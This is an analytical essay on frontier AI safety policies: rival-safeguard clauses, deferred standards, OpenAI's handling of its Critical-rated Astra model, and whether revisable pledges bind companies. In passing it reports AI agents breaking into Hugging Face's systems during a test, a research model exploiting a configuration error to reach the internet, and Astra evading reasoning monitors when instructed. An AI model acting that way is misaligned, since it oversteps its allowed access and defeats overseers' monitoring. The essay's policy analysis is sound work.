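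Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This is a fair description of the policy since October 2024, but in the first thirteen months the warning covered only an emergency.

### Rivals' safeguards in ordinary release decisions

OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions of those now in force. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four: OpenAI must confirm the change, acknowledge it, check that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause extends even to Critical systems. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the rival must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI would still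 have to keep stronger ones.

A less conspicuous passage in OpenAI's framework may matter more in practice. Whenever the company's internal advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning comparable models that other companies have released and the public evidence of their safeguards. This passage does not include the four conditions, so OpenAI could decide that weaker safeguards were "sufficient" partly because of a rival's model, without announcing that it had adjusted anything. The framework does not specify how the two passages fit together, though one could argue that the more specific clause, with its four conditions, should govern any real reduction.

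Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has only the ordinary kind of review. For risks of misuse, it reasons that if similar public models have few safeguards, the marginal risk from its own release "is likely low". It considers this alongside other factors, including how well its own safeguards work. It may also accept its protection against theft as adequate if this matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. The passage does not specify which others, so a careless company could set the standard.

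Google DeepMind does not list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for releasing models that could automate AI research. This is sensible, because a model that sabotages its own developer's research adds danger however badly other companies guard their models. Rivals' safeguards matter more for weapons misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the least guarded model on the market, so releasing another poorly guarded one may add little risk.

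Google DeepMind (2025) had given its general reason earlier, when it called security a "collective-action problem" in which one developer's precautions lose much of their social value if others do not follow. The competitor clause itself is the passage on accepting risk.

### Starting high or starting low

GovAI describes the 2026 rewrite of the RSP as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker ones and adds to them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. (The lower starting point is the existing ASL-3 protections.)

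An example with two invented companies, Alder and Birch, shows how much the change matters. Alder is about to build a model with a dangerous capability and can use either strong or basic safeguards. The table gives Alder's duty under each kind of clause.

| What Alder knows about Birch | Alder starts high and may loosen | Alder starts low and must tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Birch is far behind | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards, while Alder believes it leads |
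| Birch is close, and its safeguards are clearly strong | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards |
| Birch is close, and its safeguards are clearly weak | Alder may weaken its own | No duty beyond basic safeguards |
| Birch is close, and Alder cannot tell how good its safeguards are | Strong safeguards | No duty beyond basic safeguards |

The columns differ only in the last row, where a company is unsure about a rival's safeguards. Under the old arrangement, that doubt was a reason for Anthropic to keep its strong safeguards, but now it leaves Anthropic with no duty to add them. The change of baseline would make little difference to what companies had to do if they could see each other's safeguards perfectly, but they cannot, and Anthropic expects such doubt to be common. It wrote of its three scenarios that "[i]n many cases, we will not have enough information" and that it would have to use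 its best judgment.

The old clause was not quite as firm as the left-hand column, because version 2.0 set no standard of proof. Anthropic could have acted on a suspicion that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause fits the column better because it requires rigorous confirmation.

The two leading scenarios in Anthropic's current policy may already be relevant. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI-research threshold. Anthropic declared that threshold met in November, based on future models. If Anthropic will "imminently" develop such a model, whether it must delay depends on its rivals. It may continue if a rival is close behind and has poor safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess.

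### When both companies have the same clause

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both start with strong safeguards and a clause like the one in RSP 2.0. The clause has no effect as long as both keep those safeguards. But if Birch lets its safeguards slip, that meets the condition in Alder's clause, and Alder may lower its own. Alder's weaker safeguards then meet the condition in Birch's clause, so Birch can cite them as a reason not to restore its own.

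Both companies could be telling the truth about their marginal risk. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both models have strong safeguards and 10% if either has weak ones, because attackers will use whichever model is easier to misuse. Once Birch's safeguards are weak, the chance is 10% whatever Alder does, so Alder's weak safeguards add no risk. The same is true of Birch's once Alder's are weak. Yet together the companies have added nine percentage points, which they could remove by both strengthening their safeguards. So although marginal risk is a reasonable measure of what one company can change alone, it is a poor measure of responsibility when several companies use it to excuse the same danger.

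OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would prevent this spiral, because Alder and Birch cannot each be more protective than the other. If both kept that condition and could rank each other's safeguards, they could both comply only by returning to their original standard.

The condition gives much less protection if a third company has very weak safeguards and no such clause. Alder and Birch could then both lower their safeguards to slightly above the third company's level. They would also have to find that overall risk had not meaningfully risen, but this becomes easier to argue as the third company gets more careless.

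If Alder and Birch both start with weak safeguards, neither has to improve until one voluntarily adopts strong safeguards and can prove it. The other must then match them. This could work well between two companies, and it gives a careful company a reason to publish evidence. With more companies the arrangement becomes fragile, because Anthropic's duty requires strong evidence about every competitor near the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Most may be too far behind to count, but a single careless one near the front would release Anthropic from the duty.

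Anthropic's third scenario avoids this problem because a single competitor with one better safeguard can trigger it. GovAI welcomed it as support for a "race to the top" and urged other companies to copy it. However, it covers only improvements that would cost Anthropic about as much as they cost the competitor, and it requires only a significant effort.

### The argument against pausing alone

Marginal risk is an argument that a company's stricter safeguards would do little good. Anthropic's argument for its 2026 rewrite is more ambitious, because it holds that pausing alone could do harm. It has four premises, of which Anthropic leaves the last largely implicit:

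1. The danger to the public depends on what all leading developers do.
2. If one careful company pauses, others will continue with weak safeguards.
3. The least careful companies will then set the pace, and the company that paused will lose its ability to do useful safety research.
4. This loss would do more harm than the company's own inadequately guarded model.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second assumes that a pause would not influence anyone else, which is less certain. GovAI thought the warning sent by a pause could have spurred action on the collective action problem. No one knows whether governments or rivals would have responded, but a policy that treats their conduct as fixed leaves out one of the main reasons for pausing.

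Whether the third premise holds depends on how long the pause lasts and how close the rivals are. A company could probably catch up after pausing for a few weeks, but perhaps not after pausing for a year.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the company is badly placed to judge. Any leading developer can believe that it is the careful one and that the world is safer with it in front. Anthropic may be right about this, but its policy gives outsiders no checkable estimate of the two harms. If several companies reason this way, each will continue for the sake of safety while the others count it among their reckless competitors.

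Even if all four premises hold, they justify an exemption only from precautions that would make a company lose its competitive position. Many safeguards do not require a long delay, so a company that accepts the argument can still filter dangerous requests and protect its model's weights as well as it can while it continues development. METR's sample wording likewise lets a company continue scaling but still calls for rigorous testing and for giving priority to protective measures.

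### Who judges the trigger

In all these texts, the company itself decides whether its rivals' conduct meets the trigger, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. As GovAI noted, the old RSP clause gave the company an incentive to find marginal risk small. The incentive under the new clauses is to find the evidence about competitors less than "strong".

Anthropic has added a partial check. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two executives who normally do so. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide danger high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe what it did to encourage regulation. This is a considerable improvement on the footnote in version 2.0, because two more bodies must approve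 the argument and outsiders would at least see it, apart from any redactions. But the check does not cover a decision by Anthropic that a scenario requiring delay does not apply.

Outsiders can test how easily a rival's public model gives dangerous help, but they can learn much less about how well the rival protects the model's weights or what its staff do with unreleased models. OpenAI's ordinary review relies on "public evidence" of other companies' safeguards, so OpenAI may underestimate a rival that keeps good security secret. A company that wants competitors to match its safeguards therefore has to publish proof of them, and some of that proof would help people trying to steal the weights.

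### Whether anyone has invoked a clause

Anthropic probably never used its loosening clause. When it replaced the clause in February 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It also did not present its voluntary pauses of November 2026 as required under the new scenarios.

Public acknowledgement is one of the conditions of OpenAI's clause, so OpenAI would break the clause by using it secretly. The clause is presumably still in force, since OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework in May as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has invoked the clause by looking for a public acknowledgement. Rivals' weak safeguards could still have influenced a release without one, because OpenAI's advisory group and Google DeepMind can both take those safeguards into account in an ordinary review.

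## Standards and deliveries promised for later

A deferred standard leaves a duty undefined, unlike a competitor clause, which makes it uncertain whether the duty will apply. Companies also promise to deliver things later, such as a document by a certain date or a share of their computing power over several years.

Companies have a good reason to defer, because safeguards are hard to specify for a model that can do things no model has yet done, and a company that tries may commit itself to the wrong ones. A long appendix to OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists possible safeguards for models at "High", the lower of the framework's two danger levels. They range from identity checks on customers to monitors that interrupt a model's actions, and OpenAI warned that many of the techniques needed further research. The framework has no such appendix for "Critical", the higher level.

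Deferring a standard is also convenient for the company, which gets credit now and takes on the burden later, when it may have a product waiting for release. The value of a deferred standard therefore depends mostly on what the company must do until the standard exists. A due date also helps, as does having someone outside the company decide whether the result is good enough.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

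OpenAI's clause is strong by the first of these tests. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

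The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly instructed to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called that sentence "very frustrating" because OpenAI had not explained how anyone could tell or how sure they would need to be. It also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The 2025 version had in effect replaced a vague standard with a deferred one, which was arguably more honest.

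OpenAI thought it would have time to fill the gap. In April 2025 it wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before one reached that level. It also promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later it was testing Astra and had not updated the framework.

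### Astra in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. California has since sued OpenAI over such escapes. Astra was not involved, but the break-in and the findings about Astra came so close together that OpenAI's responses to them are easy to confuse.

The table combines three posts in which OpenAI gave its account: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Reinforcement learning, which comes up several times, is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

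| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the break-in, stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case |
| After the break-in, exact dates not given | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra |
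| 6 August | Concluded, after a few days of test results, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity |
| 7 August | Announced the finding; paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements; extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause; kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller-scale training continued; announced that it would revise the framework |
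| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release; was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause is weak evidence that the clause restrained OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported the pause alongside the framework's commitment to pause development at this threshold, which suggests a link. In August, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and its suspicion that Astra was Critical, but its September post attributed the pause to the break-in. If the two weeks began soon after the break-in, most of them had passed before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical.

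In response to the finding of 6 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements. On 18 August a "significant number" of workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. This selective approach fits another passage in the framework, under which OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is to "strive" for measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

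OpenAI did not mention the promise to halt in any of the three posts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains the company's internal precautions by citing the framework's separate requirement for safeguards during development.

### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

The answer depends on when the duty to halt began and when it ended, and the wording leaves both open.

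| Duty begins | Duty ends | Halt required | OpenAI's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI determines that a model is Critical, announced on 1 September | When it has specified safeguards, by 1 September | None, or very short | Complied |
| When it cannot rule out Critical, on 6 August | When it listed stricter security controls, on 7 August | About a day | Complied, or nearly |
| When it cannot rule out Critical, on 6 August | When it had a full standard for misuse and misalignment, by 1 September at the latest | Up to 26 days | Fell short, because some Astra training continued |

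The reading in the first row is the most literal, because the framework applies the halt to models that meet the Critical definition, and OpenAI did not conclude that a model met it until its September post. On this reading the clause is almost useless, because a company can keep developing a model while it investigates and writes the safeguards, then announce on the same day that the model is Critical and that the safeguards are ready. The framework also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it does not clearly extend the halt to them.

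Someone who read the clause in 2025 would more likely have expected something like the third row. They would have assumed that strong evidence that a model was Critical would stop work on it until OpenAI had decided how to make it safe. But a complete halt would have prevented OpenAI from running Astra to test whether its safeguards worked. It would also have blocked some of the safeguards themselves, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, because that training is a form of development. A better clause would have allowed testing and safety training but stopped all work that made the model more capable.

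Even by this more reasonable standard, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI delayed its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, until it had stricter requirements for the training environment, which is close to what such a clause would require. But it continued smaller-scale training, which it said was meant to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this training also improved the model.

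It is just as hard to say when OpenAI specified the standard. The list of 7 August includes isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring, but mostly without detail. By 18 August OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. The September post comes closest to stating the standard. It requires safeguards that robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws, and others that quickly detect and contain the model's own unauthorised actions. These are aims. OpenAI did not set a measurable level that a later model must reach, and the clause does not require it to publish one.

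### Who judged that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI made this judgment itself. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their delegate decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and may decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

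In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which worked on these assessments, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI did publish evidence for its judgment:

- In its tests with jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
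- In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases when OpenAI removed its production safeguards.
- Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection by monitors that read its reasoning, at least when OpenAI instructed it to try.

The last result counts against Astra, and OpenAI deserves credit for including it. The results show that Astra was safer than its predecessor in most of the ways OpenAI measured, but not that it was safe enough for a model with its abilities. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which left the filters and monitoring to catch those requests. Nobody can say whether that rate is acceptable, because OpenAI had not published a threshold beforehand. The 2025 critique had predicted this difficulty, arguing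 that safeguards which "sufficiently minimize" the risk are by definition enough at any level of danger, so the phrase gave no guidance about which safeguards a particular level needs.

OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's strongest abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers with full access to its cybersecurity skills included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Restricting access reduces the risk from misuse much more reliably than relying on a refusal rate, and OpenAI could easily have written it into a Critical standard in advance.

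The episode delayed Astra by some weeks, and the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. The framework probably contributed, because its threshold gave OpenAI a reason to tell the public about an unreleased model on 7 August, but it is harder to say that the promise to halt did.

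OpenAI's next pause, in training and evaluating its most capable models, lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It followed the discovery by OpenAI's monitors that a research model was exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Both times that OpenAI paused training across several models, something had visibly gone wrong, whereas the Critical finding alone led to a partial stop. It is easier to dispute whether a model has crossed a capability threshold than whether a security failure has occurred.

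### The revision that has not appeared

OpenAI expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it did not. This was not a breach, because "expect" is not a promise. OpenAI announced the revision twelve days after it first suspected that Astra was Critical, saying it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the document dated from 2023.

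OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This helps explain why the update came late. A deferred standard relies on the company noticing in time that a capability is near. Within days of seeing the test results, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, so waiting to write the rules until the danger was close left almost no time to write them.

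The revised framework seems not to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, offered "initial guidelines" for the evidence the company should have before continuing a training run. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Its newsroom page, *Safety*, shows no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but that description does not set rules for future models.

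The old text therefore still matters, and it also promises a halt for Critical models in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement. The self-improvement level covers AI that fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement. If OpenAI publishes a Critical standard for self-improvement before it has a model that may need one, it will have learned from its experience with Astra. If it removes the halt from the revised framework first, outsiders will be able to compare the revised text with the old one.

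### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy had set a deadline. The policy left ASL-4 largely undefined, but Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 measures, and the tests that would show when a model needed them, before reaching ASL-3.

This was a clever way to defer a standard. Anthropic did not have to guess at the details in 2023, but it would have to settle them while the danger was still a full level away, before it had an ASL-4 model whose release depended on them. A company in that position has less reason to choose a convenient standard than one that already has the model, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

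Anthropic kept part of the promise. By the end of March 2025 it had defined some of the capabilities that would require protection beyond ASL-3, including substantial help to state weapons programmes. It had not set out the ASL-4 safeguards in nearly as much detail as those for ASL-3. On 31 March, in version 2.1, it withdrew the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not arrive grouped into levels, so it was better to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

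Fifty-two days later, on 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. This did not breach the promise, because Anthropic had already amended the policy. Even without the amendment, it might have had a defence, since it activated the safeguards as a precaution and had not established that its model needed them.

Anthropic's reason is a fair objection to grouping thresholds by level, because a model can be close to one danger and far from another, and a single numbered level doesn't show the difference. But it does not explain why Anthropic stopped promising to define safeguards in advance. Anthropic could have promised, for each threshold separately, to define the next safeguards before a model reached the current one. The commitment to reconsider the list was weaker, because Anthropic could keep it without writing anything.

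The deadline was still useful because it gave outsiders an event to watch for and meant that Anthropic had to amend the policy to avoid being late. OpenAI never had to amend its clause, which set no due date for the standard. Anthropic never had to finish ASL-4, because RSP 3.0 turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The frameworks had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them.

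The signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, and the deadline seems to have worked reasonably well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs in the weeks before the summit, which suggests that the deadline made them act. METR lists twelve developers with published frameworks, just over half of the twenty signatories. Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese one, were among those that had published nothing by the summit.

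xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline only in part. It published a draft on 10 February and said that it would issue a revised version within three months. That version came out in August 2025, about three months late. xAI had answered a promise to write a standard with another promise to write one, and missed the second deadline.

Companies that were late faced no consequences, because the commitments are voluntary and contain no penalty. The deadline was useful mainly because anyone could check whether a company had met it. It did much less to improve quality, since each company chose its own thresholds and could meet the deadline with a thin document.

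The signatories also agreed that their approaches might evolve with the science, and that if they changed them, they would tell the public what had changed and why. This condition makes the revision clause more useful than simply calling a framework a "living document", because a company that changes its framework silently breaks the commitment. When Anthropic dropped the ASL-4 promise, it met the condition by giving the reason in the policy's log. OpenAI attached a list of changes and reasons to its 2025 framework.

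The condition does not require the reasons to be good, and it can conflict with the firmest promise in the same document. The signatories also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. RSP 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that promise, because Anthropic no longer accepts a general duty to stop. The revision clause is about how a company meets the commitments. Anthropic could reply that it gave its reasons at length, as the clause requires, but if a good explanation also excuses a company from meeting the commitments, the promise not to build the model means very little.

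### OpenAI's 20% of compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the "compute we've secured to date". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.

OpenAI promised to spend on safety a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so compute it acquired afterwards did not count. Many people remember the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, which would be much more. If a company had secured 100 units when it made such a promise and had 1,000 four years later, it would owe 20 units, or 2% of the later total. The same kind of wording can help outsiders when it holds a legal limit in place, as OpenAI hoped it would in its Pentagon contract, but here it fixed a quantity that everyone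 expected to grow enormously.

Other parts of the promise were unclear too. "Secured" could include machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI did not say whether the team would have a fifth of the machines throughout the four years or a fixed amount of computing time to use over that period, perhaps mostly at the end. It also did not publish how much compute it had, so outsiders could not have checked the figure under any interpretation.

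Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that May, about ten months after forming it. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

The promise mattered most in its first years, when the team was trying to start its research and a fifth of the existing compute would have been a real sacrifice. OpenAI could say that it has not broken the promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and alignment work continues elsewhere in the company. It may even have used more compute on that work by now than the 2023 figure would require, because its total compute has grown so much. The public learned of the early shortfall from people who had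 left the company, but a schedule with a minimum amount for each year, and a published figure for the total, would have shown it within twelve months.

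## Whether a pledge its author can rewrite is a commitment

Anthropic edited its own policy to drop its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, and later its promise to pause, so it breached neither. If a company can always do this, such promises may never have been commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pressed Anthropic's staff on this after RSP 3.0 came out in February 2026.

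Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collected much of the exchange. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote that the company was working out which firm commitments would have the most leverage. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm "if you are just playing around with different commitments". When Drake Thomas, another employee, described Anthropic as "committed" to some of the new reporting, Habryka proposed "intending" instead. He reasoned that if Anthropic failed to do the reporting, its staff would tell him that Karnofsky had already explained at length that the policy was not a commitment.

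### The argument in steps

Habryka did not set out a formal argument, but his objection fits one:

1. A commitment must constrain its author when keeping it is costly.
2. A company can amend its safety policy at will.
3. A company that can amend a rule at will can always do so instead of bearing the cost of keeping it.
4. So the policy constrains nothing, and it is not a commitment.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step, which is easy to overlook. A company may have the power to amend a rule and still face consequences for amending it.

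Someone can accept the whole argument without thinking that Anthropic should have kept its promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", thought Anthropic should never have published it, and agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* contains four replies, though he did not write them as answers to this argument.

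Karnofsky always thought of the first RSP as a first version. A company writing a new kind of policy will get things wrong, and he came to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had expected. For example, readers took the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers within a few years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. This is a good reason to want the power to amend a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy still constrains a company that has that power. It also justifies adjustments better than it justifies removing the central duty. Mowshowitz thought it misleading to present that removal as the natural growth of a living document.

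Karnofsky also points out that escape clauses had been public since 2023, when METR suggested wording that would let a company continue if its rivals did. He never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone, and a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. Anyone who read METR's post had been warned, but METR's wording set demanding conditions, and Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. A narrow escape clause also suggests that the rule applies the rest of the time, because a nonbinding rule wouldn't need one.

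The most relevant reply to the argument is that a rule can constrain a company if it is hard to change. Karnofsky rejected the description "we can revise anytime" because he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. He had expected such policies to work because a company would try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly linked to safety.

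His example is Anthropic's work to make its models harder to jailbreak for help with certain weapons, which he believes would not have succeeded without something like the RSP. Many departments with other priorities had to contribute, and a public goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate. Staff considering a change to the filters would also point out that they would have to explain it in the next published report. This testimony comes from the person who led the rewrite, and he is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, but it is evidence that a policy Anthropic could rewrite changed what its employees did.

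The year of work is weaker evidence, because drafting a long new policy takes time even if nobody resists it. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, was not reassured by Karnofsky's answer either. He took Karnofsky to be saying only that the commitments were inconvenient to revise and should be less so.

Finally, Karnofsky argues that an honest smaller promise is better than a large one the company will not keep. He does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, however it was worded. If he is right, the old promise could have misled regulators into thinking that companies had the problem under control, and removing it gave them a more accurate picture. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic showed more integrity by announcing the change than it would have by quietly breaking the promise later. Karnofsky has a strong argument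 for withdrawing the promise, but in making it he concedes much of the sceptic's case about the promise while it was in force.

### What Anthropic's staff had said

These replies rely on the text of the policy and METR's post, but many people had learned about the policy from Anthropic's employees. Habryka reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a way for the company to bind itself in advance. Some also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

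Those conversations were private, but one exchange from 2023 is public. A critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. In 2026 Hubinger said he had defended only the clarity of the text and had not claimed that it would stay the same. Thomas, too, thought critics were reading too much into the quotation. But the critic had asked what Anthropic would actually do, and describing the current text answered at most part of that question.

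Hubinger also argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that starting with voluntary commitments is one of the most effective ways to shape regulation. On that view, a pledge only has to last until governments turn it into law. He now thinks people should rely less on voluntary commitments leading to regulation.

The most persuasive evidence comes from Thomas, because he was criticising his own side. He wrote that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than RSP 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. He also said no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was supposed to be. He and Habryka both exempted Karnofsky, who they thought had been consistent.

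Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked Thomas whether Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter ones. Thomas expected that they had been used to dismiss critics and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had played some role in recruitment. On voluntary rules, he said the aim had been to make regulation more likely.

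This rejoinder shows that Anthropic benefited from people believing that the policy constrained it, but does not prove that it did. Someone who took a job there because of the promise to pause cannot get those years back when Anthropic drops the promise. The warnings in the policy's text are a weaker excuse if employees were telling people that the policy was firmer than those warnings implied.

### Promises that become inconvenient

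Economists have studied a similar problem in governments, which can usually change their own rules too. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that always does what is best at the time can end up with a worse result than one that sticks to a rule. This holds even if the government has good aims and knows exactly what its policies will do.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. If people do build there, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. If the government could bind itself never to protect the houses, people would not build them.

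Their main example is inflation. In their model

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x),

where u is unemployment, u* its normal rate, x inflation, xᵉ the inflation people expect, and λ a positive number. The government can push unemployment below normal only by creating more inflation than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal unemployment is 5% and that the government stays tempted to create a surprise until inflation reaches 6%. People work this out and expect 6%. The country then has 6% inflation and 5% unemployment, when it could have had 5% unemployment with no inflation at all.

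Economists call this the time-consistency problem, and the Nobel Prize (2004) background paper describes it as the key insight of the 1977 article. That insight supports the premise that a commitment must constrain its author when the author would benefit from breaking it, since the commitment is useful only if people expect the author to keep it then.

Kydland and Prescott's argument also counts against part of Karnofsky's position. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening, but that is the discretion they warn about. Anthropic's teams are like the people building on the flood plain. If they expect the company to reconsider a pause once the safeguards are late, and to conclude that pausing would only help its rivals, they have less reason to finish the safeguards on time.

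The result applies only where people act now on what they expect later. Kydland and Prescott compare a rule that holds with no rule at all, so they do not show that a rule its author can change is useless. In their model, nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect earlier expectations, so the next question is whether anything could.

### Rules that cost something to break

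Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that an audience can make a pledge binding even when its author can rewrite it. Governments create independent central banks and fixed exchange rates by decree and can abolish them the same way, yet these institutions still restrain governments. Lohmann explains that a government faces an "audience cost" when it breaks its own rule. Voters may remove it, investors may move their money abroad, and other governments may stop cooperating. The rule marks a line, so many people can see when the government has crossed it. She illustrates this by contrasting a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marriage with a couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives.

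This weakens the third step of the sceptical argument. A company that can amend a pledge will still keep it as long as the reaction to changing it would hurt the company more than keeping the pledge does. How much the pledge constrains the company therefore depends on who is watching and what they can do. The people who follow the RSP closely are mostly specialists and Anthropic's own staff. They can criticise, resign or refuse to join, but they cannot vote anyone out.

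Lohmann also explains how an audience can excuse some broken rules without making the rest worthless. A small, well-informed audience can tell a justified exception from an opportunistic one, whereas millions of voters can react only to something simple, such as a devaluation. This partly supports Karnofsky, who wrote that it "should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". But outsiders often cannot tell good reasons from bad, as with the insider amendment of May 2025. In such cases it makes sense to presume that loosening a commitment is unjustified unless the company provides evidence that it is justified.

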